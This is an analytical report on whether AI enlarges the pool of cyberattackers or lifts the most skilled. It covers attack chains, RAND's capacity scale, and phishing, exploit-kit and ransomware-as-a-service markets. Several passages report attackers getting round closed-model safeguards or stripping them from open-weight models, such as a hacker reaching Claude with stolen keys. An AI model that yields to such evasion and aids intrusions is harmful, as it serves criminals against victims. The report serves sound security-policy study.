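# Does AI add more attackers or make the best attackers better?

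## What is the difference between more attackers and better attackers?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or misuse someone else's computers, usually to get money or information. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make such attacks a bigger problem in two ways. It may enable more people to attack, and it may let the most skilled attackers do things they couldn't do before. In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) asked about the two effects separately because they may call for different policies. Many organisations already fall to simple tricks, and Hamin and Scott doubted that they would hold up well if more attackers brought a surge of even mediocre attacks. If skilled attackers improve, the worry is that states could spy on or sabotage systems that now keep them out.

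### Who attacks, and how

Attackers range from novices, who cannot write or adapt attack tools, to organised criminals and state intelligence services. Criminals mostly want money. CyBOK's *Adversarial Behaviours*, part of an academic reference work on security, describes how their trade has changed over recent decades from lone offenders to a market of cooperating specialists. Some developers rent out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and others sell phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake login pages that collect passwords. States attack mainly to spy and sometimes to sabotage.

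Criminals account for most of the visible activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that in 2024 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated attackers as by state-backed ones. That ratio covers only detected intrusions. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND point out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that most state-level intrusions go undiscovered for years, so states' true share is probably higher.

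An attack is a sequence of steps, which security researchers call an attack chain. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use a version with seven stages that the arms company Lockheed Martin devised:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares a malicious file or program.
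3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: a software flaw or a human mistake lets the program run.
5. Installation: the program settles in so that the attacker can keep access.
6. Command and control: the attacker steers it from a distance.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data, encrypts files or does whatever else the attack was for.

Real attacks often repeat steps, skip some or take them in another order, but an attack fails if any necessary step fails, which limits how many people can carry one out. Someone who can write a perfect phishing email but cannot move around inside a company's network gains little from the email. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, labour or expertise or that are hardest to repeat on many targets. AI that helps with a bottleneck can allow people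 who used to get stuck there to complete an attack, whereas help with an easy stage changes little.

One common bottleneck is finding a software flaw to exploit. A known vulnerability is a flaw that has a fix, but some users have not installed it. To use one, an attacker only has to find a machine that has not been updated. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, often because the software's maker does not know about it. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding one can take expert analysts months. RAND gives $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost of buying or developing a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. RAND adds that such figures overstate the cost to states, which stockpile and reuse these capabilities.

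### The scale of operational capacity

To compare operations with such different resources, RAND sorted them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table condenses the definitions, which RAND reprinted in a follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget, up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; also experienced hackers who attack at random |
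| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | World-renowned criminal groups; also insiders with special access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state support | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state support | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

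The scale rates operations rather than the people who run them, so even a skilled gang is running an OC1 operation when it sends the same crude attack to thousands of addresses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, uses the scale to classify attackers by the hardest operation each would perform. An OC3 attacker, for example, would perform operations up to OC3 but no higher. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it, and the boundaries between classes are points on a continuum.

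The experts whom RAND consulted for the follow-up judged that even the lowest class of attacker, OC1, could feasibly get an AI company's secrets by several methods, such as using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. These methods rely on the defender's mistakes and need little technical skill.

The scale also combines expertise with labour. Ten professionals working for months can do more than one, even if none of them has special knowledge. An AI agent, a model that carries out many steps by itself with software tools, could supply some of that labour and move a single person up the scale without teaching them anything. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported such cases in September 2026. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, a lone political hacker, a loose group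 of criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. The company selected its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so they show that people can move up the scale this way but not how many have.

### Attacker count, throughput and ceiling

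The attacker count is the number of people or groups able and willing to carry out a given kind of attack. Throughput is the number of attacks one attacker makes in a given period. The ceiling is the hardest attack any attacker can carry out at a given time. Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results from having AI, and it can show up in any of these quantities.

Attacks can increase because there are more attackers or because each attacker carries out more of them. Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten companies a year, for a total of 1,000 attacks. If another 100 gangs join them, the total rises to 2,000. It also rises to 2,000 if the original gangs use AI to work twice as fast. A rise in incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI has brought in new attackers. The difference matters to the police, because arresting one gang prevents ten attacks a year if the number of gangs has doubled,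 and twenty if their speed has.

Murray and colleagues distinguish more attackers from better attackers in their models, where the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year are separate factors. They describe their results using three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is more attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims. To look for target uplift, they paired scenarios with small and large targets. One pair has OC3 ransomware criminals attacking a small company and a large one, and another has OC4 attackers targeting a small infrastructure site and a large one.

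Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a simpler distinction between capability uplift, which boosts attackers' skills and enables more of them to launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. Capability uplift applies to both beginners and experts, since a beginner who reaches an intermediate level and an expert who invents something new have both gained capability. A single change can produce both kinds of uplift. If AI cuts the search for a zero-day from months to days, an expert can find many more of them, and a less skilled group that could not have spent months searching can now attempt it.

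Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale but had not yet brought disruptive change. They based this on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on their own tests. The finding is dated because later models are far stronger than the one they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved none of their 12 hardest tasks.

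Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew an earlier version of this distinction in biology, assigning each effect to a different kind of tool. Language models, which explain existing knowledge and help with practical problems, would make existing capabilities available to more people. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to design proteins or other biological agents, would let sophisticated groups make biological agents more harmful than any that exist now. Together, the two kinds of tool would put these more harmful agents within reach of many more people.

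Sandbrink did not think this division would be permanent. Design tools could also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing, and language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. He also called most of these risks speculative and was careful about what counts as uplift. In one exercise he cites, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and found information relevant to causing a pandemic, but no comparison group tried the same with an ordinary internet search, so nobody can say how much the chatbots added. The number of specialised tools has grown quickly since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together.

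Separating the two effects by tool works less well in computer security, because the same general-purpose model can write a phishing email for a beginner and search for a zero-day vulnerability. Telling them apart requires looking at which attackers gain and how difficult the tasks are.

### An invented example

Imagine a country where attacks are ranked by difficulty, from level 1 upward, and everyone who can attack is willing to. Anyone who can carry out attacks at one level can also carry out easier ones. At the start, 3,000 people can carry out level 1 attacks, 800 can reach level 2, and so on up to two people who can reach level 5. Nobody can reach level 6. The table gives the starting numbers and three ways AI might change them.

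| People able to attack at | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3,000 | 800 | 150 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Case A | 8,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Case B | 3,000 | 800 | 150 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Case C | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 40 | 0 |

Case A adds many beginners. The number of level 1 attackers nearly triples and the number of level 2 attackers grows fivefold, but a bank that is safe against everything below level 3 has no more attackers to fear than before. In case B, the number of attackers at every existing level stays the same, but the two best attackers learn to do something nobody could do before. Most potential victims would notice no change, but the few targets that only a level 6 attack can breach would lose their protection.

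Case C is harder to classify. The ceiling is still at level 5, so by that measure the best attackers are no better. Yet the number of people has risen tenfold at level 3, fifteenfold at level 4 and twentyfold at level 5. An organisation that only level 5 attackers could threaten now faces forty of them instead of two. Counting only the newcomers at levels 1 and 2 would not distinguish case C from case A, and watching only for new kinds of attack would reveal no change at all. The common question of whether AI raises the floor or the ceiling of attackers' skill is too coarse because it leaves out the middle and upper levels, where the added danger in case C lies.

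Attackers also differ in throughput, the number of attacks each makes in a given time. If each of the forty people in case C makes one level 5 attack a year, two people with AI agents could match their total by making twenty each. Arresting those two would end the attacks, at least for a while, whereas arresting two of the forty would leave thirty-eight attackers.

### What a model can do and what attackers can do

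None of these numbers can be taken directly from a test of an AI model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose language model that had by itself found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports this but still calls fears about autonomous attacks misplaced, because it sees the urgent problem as AI making existing methods faster. Both can be true, since attackers may not be doing everything a model can do. Google's observations from about the same time fit the CSIS view. State-backed groups were using its Gemini model at nearly every stage of an attack but had found no really new use for it, according to CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* (February 2026).

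The gap between what a model can do and what attackers can do with it depends partly on their access to it. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can apply safeguards such as refusing requests, watching for misuse, banning accounts or checking identities. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, and Sandbrink noted that users can then remove any safeguards the developer built in. Murray and colleagues assume in their estimates that attackers get full use of a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model.

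In the invented country, a model able to carry out level 6 attacks would change nothing as long as its developer kept it away from attackers. Safeguards that stopped beginners but not determined experts would lead to something like case B. If the developer published the model's files, people at every level could gain, and the ceiling might rise too.

People also get around restrictions on closed models. The lone hacker in Anthropic's report used stolen access keys to reach Claude. Two undergraduates at a Chinese university ran Claude around the clock on vulnerability research, and CyberScoop reports that they found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. If most of those flaws were real, the students are an example of case C, in which newcomers do work that until recently took experts months.

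## How did kits and rented services multiply attackers before AI?

By 2006, criminals who could write attack tools were selling them to people who could not. The trade later expanded to rented malware, subscription phishing services and ransomware run as a partnership. This trade is the closest precedent for AI that helps novices. It is unusually well documented for a criminal business because police have seized the computers of some services and hackers have leaked the database of another.

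### Paying once and selling many times

Suppose a programmer puts $60,000 worth of work into a phishing kit. If only the programmer uses it, they have to steal at least that much to break even. But an extra copy costs almost nothing, so if 600 people want one, the programmer can recover the cost by charging each of them $100. More generally, if building the kit costs F and serving each of n buyers costs c (for hosting or support, say), the average cost per buyer is F/n + c. As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero and the price can fall towards c.

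For $100, the buyer gets a product that would otherwise have taken months of skilled work. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), a study of criminal markets, says buyers can replace technical knowledge with "knowing what to buy". If the product covers a bottleneck in the attack, more people can get past it. The seller earns money without attacking anyone directly and leaves much of the risk to the customers.

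Some parts of an attack are hard to sell this way. Van Wegberg and colleagues drew on transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses make what they need and when they buy it. Open markets suit standard goods because a buyer who dislikes one seller can switch to another. A tool tailored to one victim has only one likely customer, and criminals cannot go to court if a deal goes wrong. The theory therefore predicts that criminals will make such tools themselves or trade them within small, trusted groups. If the theory is right, markets should make the standard parts of an attack widely available, while custom parts stay scarce.

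### Exploit kits and rented malware

Commodity malware is malicious software that its makers sell or share ready-made with many users. One common kind steals passwords from infected computers. In 2022 criminals could rent the software that controls such programs for $75 a week or $125 to $200 a month, according to *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023). Renters still had to get the malware onto other people's computers, and exploit kits were one way to do it.

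An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An exploit kit bundles several exploits for web browsers and their add-ons. In a typical infection described in *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012), a victim visits a hacked website, which redirects the browser to a server running the kit. The kit identifies the browser and operating system and tries a matching exploit. If the victim has not installed the relevant update, the kit can install whatever malware its customer has chosen. The customer does not need to understand browser flaws, but still needs malware and a supply of visitors.

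A licence for one kit, Phoenix, cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by 2012. The developer of another kit, Blackhole, also rented out ready-configured servers for up to $500 a month and handled updates, domain names and support. Customers of other services only had to supply a malicious program and pay for each computer it reached. The service bought visitors from website owners, in one case for $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits.

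Grier and colleagues followed 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had found to see how much crime depended on these kits. They also collected more than 10,000 malicious programs, ran them in a sealed environment and sorted them by behaviour. More than 47% of the web domains where an infection began led to a recognisable exploit kit, and Blackhole alone accounted for 28%. The true share may be higher, because most of the other domains led straight to a program file, which didn't show whether a kit had been involved.

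Kits delivered at least 32 families of malware, and Blackhole delivered the widest range. Grier and colleagues took Blackhole's range as a sign that many different criminals relied on it. But the number of families is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one gang can run several families and many gangs can share one. The data show that a few developers supported a large part of this kind of crime, but not how many of their customers would have attacked without kits.

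### Phishing kits that cheated their users

Some phishing kits were free. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish* (2008), studied kits that mostly imitated banks and auction sites. A user could set one up by uploading it to a web server and changing the one line of code that set where stolen passwords were emailed. Over two months the researchers gathered 503 working kits, 353 from sites that gave kits away and 150 from live phishing sites, mostly ones whose operators had forgotten to delete the original package.

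Cova and colleagues ran each kit on an isolated server, used a program to fill in the forms with made-up details, and recorded where the details went. In 129 of the giveaway kits and 61 of the live ones, a copy of the details also went to an address hidden in the code. The recipient was probably the kit's author, who collected passwords while novices did the work and took the risk of putting the site online. Twenty of the live kits used hidden addresses that also appeared in kits from the giveaway sites, so their users had apparently not noticed them. Cova and colleagues concluded that the kits victimized both the people who typed in their passwords and the inexperienced phishers who used the kits.

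A novice who gets cheated is still an attacker to the person who loses a password. So the number of attackers can rise even if newcomers make little money, as long as someone else profits from recruiting them.

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) covers 1,300 kits seen between 2020 and 2023, most of which still used simple, known techniques. According to the study, kits made large phishing campaigns cheaper and opened them to people with little technical expertise, but their predictable design also made them easier to detect. Police shut down 16shop, which sold phishing kits, in August 2023, after 70,000 people had used it. Its kits sold for $60 to $150, according to The Record's *Phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost shut down in global operation*.

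### LabHost

LabHost, which a criminal group set up in 2021, rented out phishing kits by subscription. For an average of $249 a month, customers could choose from more than 170 fake websites, which LabHost hosted for them. Its control panel, LabRat, captured the one-time codes that many websites require in addition to a password, so a novice could get past a defence that would have stopped a simple copy of a login page. According to *Phishers caught on the hook*, by Estonia's state information security authority (RIA), LabHost's administrators also gave technical support over the messaging service Telegram. The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, reported that there was a video tutorial too.

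Police in 19 countries acted against LabHost, a paid service for creating fraudulent websites, in April 2024 and arrested 37 suspects. The Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* reports that by the beginning of 2024 LabHost had 2,000 registered, paying users, who had created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites. Users who wanted to target victims internationally paid £200 to £300 a month. Just under 70,000 people in the UK had entered their details into a fake site. Worldwide, the service had obtained 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords.

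Europol's *Organised crime online* (2025) puts the number of users at over 10,000. That figure may include people who had stopped paying or never paid, but even the lower count is large for a service that a small group could run.

LabHost's income suggests that many of these people did not stay long. The service received $1,173,000 in total, enough for about 4,700 months of subscription at the average fee. That is a little more than two months each for 2,000 users, or less than half a month each for 10,000. Some users may have joined shortly before the police acted or chosen cheaper plans, and others may have given up because they were not making money. The police figures don't show how many gave up for that reason, because they count stolen data rather than profits, and a thief makes nothing from a card number until someone turns it into goods or cash.

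Europol said at the time, according to The Record, that such platforms were "significantly expanding the pool of threat actors". This is plausible given how much of the work LabHost did for its customers. But some of them had probably committed fraud before and subscribed to save time. In those cases, the service helped them commit fraud faster without adding new attackers. No agency has published a count of first-time offenders.

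### Ransomware-as-a-service

Ransomware attacks take more work than phishing, and several groups share that work. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main roles. The operator writes and maintains the ransomware and controls the keys that unlock victims' files. Affiliates choose the victims, install the ransomware and usually negotiate the payment. An affiliate who cannot break into a company can often buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who sells entry to compromised computers or accounts.

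Affiliates usually get 80% of a ransom and the operator gets 20%. In most schemes the victim pays the operator, who passes on the affiliate's share. LockBit, which appeared in 2019 and became one of the largest such services, let affiliates collect the money themselves. It secured its commission by keeping control of the decryption tool that victims were paying for.

This arrangement gives operators a reason to recruit widely, because an extra affiliate costs them little and may pay a joining fee. Operators take a share of every ransom an affiliate collects, and an affiliate who fails loses mostly their own time and money. Operators still run some risk, because a careless or disgruntled affiliate can expose the others.

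### How many LockBit affiliates made money

In February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) announced that it had infiltrated LockBit's systems. Officials believed the group was responsible for 25% of all ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence*. The NCA's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published that May, tracked 194 affiliates from joining to payment. LockBit later relaunched, and in May 2025 someone leaked the database of its new affiliate website, which Gray and colleagues used to make a similar count.

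| Stage reached | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 75 |
| Prepared at least one attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | About 80 | 10 |

In the earlier period, up to 114 of the 194 affiliates, or 59%, never made any money from LockBit, although they had paid thousands to join. They had the same ransomware as the affiliates who succeeded, but some may have failed to break into a company and others may have had victims who refused to pay. The National Crime Agency stressed that the affiliates who earned nothing still did an unknown amount of damage.

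The affiliates who did succeed also had very unequal results. LockBit's users prepared more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, an average of about 47 for each affiliate who prepared any. One affiliate, whom LockBit claimed to have expelled for attacking a children's hospital, went on to prepare 127 attacks and negotiate with 50 victims. Murray and colleagues cite $91 million in ransoms from about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023. The average was about $53,000 per attack, but many victims paid nothing and a few paid far more.

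The relaunched service was much easier to join. It charged $777 and promised recruits a Lamborghini. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same leak and found that LockBit had labelled 62 of the 75 accounts "newbie", though the label may only mean that they were new to the programme. Only ten accounts received a ransom, which is consistent with weaker recruits. However, the leaked records cover little more than four months, so some affiliates may have been paid later.

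Gray and colleagues report that the share of compromises that led to a payment fell from 54% before the police operation to 11.5% after it. The two percentages appear to measure different things. The 54% matches the 80 affiliates who were paid out of the 148 who prepared attacks, while the 11.5% matches 18 ransom payments out of 156 attacks prepared against companies. The share of affiliates who were paid fell from 54% to 19%. This drop is smaller than the reported one but still steep, and the shorter period after the operation probably explains part of it.

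A shared supplier also gives the police a single target. By May 2024 the number of active LockBit affiliates had fallen to 69, and LockBit's average monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. These figures overstate the effect on ransomware as a whole if some affiliates moved to other services. Even so, arresting that many independent attackers one by one would have been much harder.

### How much of cybercrime was for sale

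LockBit and LabHost are success stories, but the trade as a whole may have been less impressive. Van Wegberg and colleagues measured the trade on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. These markets sold mainly drugs, but some 44,000 listings offered digital or miscellaneous goods. The researchers labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. Only buyers could leave reviews, so they used the number of reviews as a minimum estimate of sales.

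The researchers compared what was on offer with what a criminal would need for eight common kinds of cybercrime, such as extortion and card fraud. Products for other criminals brought in more than $8 million over the period. About 93% of that came from a category they called cash-out, which covers stolen card details, access to bank accounts and ways of laundering money. Malware brought in less than $58,000 and exploits less than $18,000. The researchers found no offers for three of the things criminals needed, including customer support for dealing with victims.

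Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that the trade in kits and services was "spottier" than earlier accounts had suggested. They pointed to ransomware, which the FBI estimated had earned criminals more than $1 billion in 2016. Malware, ways of distributing it and cash-out services all seemed to be on sale. If these were enough to start a ransomware business, such profits should have drawn in many newcomers and made sales of all three boom. Sales grew but did not boom, so the researchers inferred that some essential steps were still hard to buy.

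The main weakness of this argument is that the markets van Wegberg and colleagues studied were, as they acknowledged, a poor fit for subscriptions and affiliate programmes. Blackhole rented out servers, LabHost charged by the month and LockBit took a share of the ransom, so the study would have missed much of the business done by services like these. Its low figures for malware are therefore weak evidence that little malware was sold or rented. The finding that some steps are hard to outsource is better supported, because it fits what happened at LockBit. LockBit's affiliates had professional ransomware and could buy access from brokers, yet most earned nothing.

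### What the services did for skilled attackers

Rented services helped skilled criminals as well as novices. A developer who leaves the break-ins to others can work on the software full time, and an experienced intruder no longer has to write ransomware. Castaño and colleagues compared LockBit 2.0, released in 2021, with its 2022 successor. The two shared more than 25 catalogued techniques, but the newer version had more advanced ways of gaining control of a computer and avoiding its defences. Every affiliate could use the improvements, and the best intruders could probably do the most with them.

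Rental fees from many less skilled customers could also help pay for better attacks by a smaller group. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (January 2013) reported that Blackhole's author had done so well from rentals that he had begun buying custom exploits. He put them in a much more expensive kit that he offered to far fewer people.

There is less evidence that the services made the best attackers better. The security firm Trail of Bits examined 18 exploits in the 20 leading crime kits and traced the crucial code in each exploit to a security researcher, a security company's blog or an espionage campaign, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013). The kit makers were mostly copying methods that more capable people had developed. Leaked state tools reach criminals in the same way.

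Custom exploits like those Blackhole's author bought could have been an exception, but state teams had the resources to develop or buy them too. The services therefore seem to have made the best criminals more capable without raising the overall ceiling much. In the invented country of the previous section, this would look like case C, where more people can reach the middle and upper levels but nobody reaches a new one.

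### How an AI model differs from a kit

AI can also be built into the kits and services that criminals sell. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, since they already sold other tools as services. Buyers would still depend on a criminal supplier, unlike would-be attackers who use a general-purpose model directly.

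Kits and AI differ in who pays the fixed cost. A kit's author has to recover it from criminals, so enough of them must want the same thing. In the example at the start of this section, the author would not spend $60,000 on a kit for attacking one obscure payment system if only three people would buy it. AI companies pay to develop their models because they expect millions of lawful users. A criminal who wants help with an unusual target pays only to use the model, or for the computer to run it on, and does not have to wait for a market.

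Models are also more flexible. LabHost's users mostly chose from a menu and had to ask for anything else, whereas a model can write a message for any company in almost any language and suggest another approach if the first fails. This may make attacks harder to recognise. Grier and colleagues could identify exploit kits by patterns in their web addresses because many customers were running the same author's software. If attackers have a model write something new each time, their attacks may not share such patterns, although they may still reuse servers or methods that can be used to identify them.

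A kit does have the advantage that other people have already used it. A novice may be unable to tell whether a program written by a model works, or to fix it if it doesn't. Some kits fail too, and 26 of the 379 different free kits that Cova and colleagues downloaded were broken. But someone who sells a service has a commercial reason to fix it and to help customers who get stuck.

Buying from criminals is an obstacle. The customer has to find a seller, pay in advance and hope that the product does not contain a hidden address like the ones in the free phishing kits. The police may also get the seller's records. After LabHost closed, 800 of its users received messages showing that the police knew how much they had paid and how many sites they had used. People who use a closed model avoid criminal sellers but still face its developer's safeguards, while those who run an open-weight model on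 their own computers have no supplier watching them.

This last difference is one of degree, because sellers can lose control of their kits too. In September 2022 someone leaked the program that LockBit used to prepare its ransomware, and Gray and colleagues note that people outside the affiliate programme then used it widely. But the leaked program could only make LockBit ransomware, while an open-weight model can help with many tasks.

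Models do not replace everything the services provide. LockBit had a name that victims recognised and a website where it published stolen data, and the cash-out sellers had stolen cards and ways to launder money. A model can explain how these work, but it does not supply criminal contacts or a bank account in someone else's name. The record of LockBit's affiliates also suggests that good software is not enough for most newcomers, so a model that only wrote better ransomware would probably not help many of them. An AI agent that could break into a company's network and find the valuable data would be a bigger change, because it would do the work LockBit left to its affiliates.

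## Why do most possible attacks never happen?

Attackers can have far more opportunities than they use. In 2016 two criminals hired a programmer to check leaked passwords automatically, and the program found more than 100,000 sets of credentials that gave access to private code on GitHub. The criminals ranked the affected companies by the popularity of their websites and attacked the top one, Uber. They had used only one other set of credentials by the time the police arrested them, according to *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026).

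Sanabria, a security analyst, concludes that there are more easy targets than attackers to exploit them. The case shows that lack of access did not hold these two back, but it is less clear what did, because the police caught them before they had more time, and many of the remaining companies may not have been worth attacking.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) describes three steps in an attack for money: choosing a target, getting in and turning the access into money. The attack makes financial sense only if the average gain per attempt, counting failures, exceeds the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and collecting the money. If an attempt costs $50 and one in 20 succeeds, each success has to bring in more than $1,000 on average. Attackers therefore need skill, time, a worthwhile target and a way to get paid. They also have to be willing to do the work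 and risk arrest. AI helps much more with some of these requirements than with others.

### Skill and working time

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the shortage of people who can carry out sophisticated attacks. Its *Offense at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a software company with 50 employees. Experts could probably break in, but they rarely try because they have more valuable targets. If AI makes expert work cheap, the company loses this protection even though its security has not changed.

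Murphy and Stone (2025) similarly argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the number of trained people directly limited the number of attacks. Most steps of an attack used to need a person, and there are far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because lawful software jobs pay well for the same skills. This inference is plausible but not conclusive, since many vulnerable companies would also go unharmed if attacking them were unprofitable.

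AI loosens both limits by coaching beginners and doing much of the work itself. Sanabria describes research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals who gave an agent instructions only a few words long. The researchers could watch because the criminals had left their control panels open to the internet. The agent failed about 90% of the time, but it cost only $4.17 per target. That is roughly $50 per successful break-in, less than the cost of an hour of a professional's time. These criminals were unusually careless, and their results don't show how common such attacks are.

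Cheap work also changes which software is worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit

A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on popular software. Suppose an attacker can make $1 per user, and an exploit for the smaller program costs $20,000 to develop. The attack would lose $10,000. If AI cuts the development cost to $2,000, the same attack would make an $8,000 profit.

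In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to expose many niche and custom systems that attackers used to ignore. They argue that the agents don't need to be expert hackers, because a criminal who can make thousands of cheap attempts can profit even if most of them fail. They consider the objection that criminals will avoid unreliable tools because a clumsy attack may give them away, but reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still made money.

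Zhuo and colleagues assume a criminal limited mainly by human labour. Their argument explains what would happen if labour were the bottleneck, but it can't establish that labour is the bottleneck.

### Finding a victim worth attacking

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many neglect basic precautions. They argued that an attack can work on some people and still lose money overall. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let a thief into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the thief could steal that way.

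*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes targeted attacks, which need work on each victim, from mass attacks such as ordinary phishing, which take hardly any more work to reach more people. A targeted attacker needs to find people or companies of above-average value, and the popularity ranking that led to Uber was a way to do this with little work.

Herley calculated how well an attacker must select targets to break even. Let d be the share of possible targets that are worth attacking, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the attacker needs a visible feature that is about T/d times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attack in 20 must succeed, T/d is 500. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that a positive mammogram is only about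 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it. An attacker who cannot select well enough has to leave most of the worthwhile targets alone.

AI can help attackers in two ways. It can gather and read information about each target, the work that made the dog's name too expensive to exploit. It can also make attempts so cheap that choosing targets well matters less. If an attempt cost a hundredth as much and a success still brought in the same amount, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and T/d would fall from 500 to 5. A test as good as a mammogram would then be more than enough. Herley's reasoning explains why attacks used to be rare, but it also implies that cheap AI could make many more of them profitable. He and the writers who warn of scarce labour disagree more about which costs matter most than about the economics.

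### Willingness and fear of arrest

Some people could make money from cybercrime but do not want to do the work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) draws on posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and on eleven interviews with people who ran booter services, which knock websites or online gamers off the internet for a fee. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance and support, such as replacing servers that hosting companies had shut down and answering customers' complaints. Forum moderators often worked for nothing or for around $20 a month.

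Few competent people were willing to manage a booter service's servers, and when one of them left, the service could quickly lose its customers. One provider lost all motivation and quit after almost a year. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about a follow-up study, reports that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime because of burnout than because of the justice system. This evidence comes from badly paid support work, and a ransomware affiliate who earns millions may put up with more boredom.

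Collier and colleagues noticed that operators rarely automated their routine work because they lacked the technical skill. AI agents could now do some of that work, which would remove one reason to quit and let a service run with fewer people. AI may also tempt some honest people by making crime look easy, but it gives most people no new reason to want to commit it.

Fear of arrest also limits attacks. According to Murphy and Stone, investigators often identify attackers by the tools they reuse, their habits and the hours they work. An agent that writes new code for each attack and works around the clock would leave fewer of these clues. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually, but think attackers will have the advantage in the short term.

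This probably matters more to serious criminals than to petty ones. Collier and colleagues found that customers of booter services generally believed, correctly, that the police would not bother with them, so AI can't reduce their fear much further. Serious criminals who use AI may still be exposed by accomplices who talk or payments that the police can follow.

### Turning access into money

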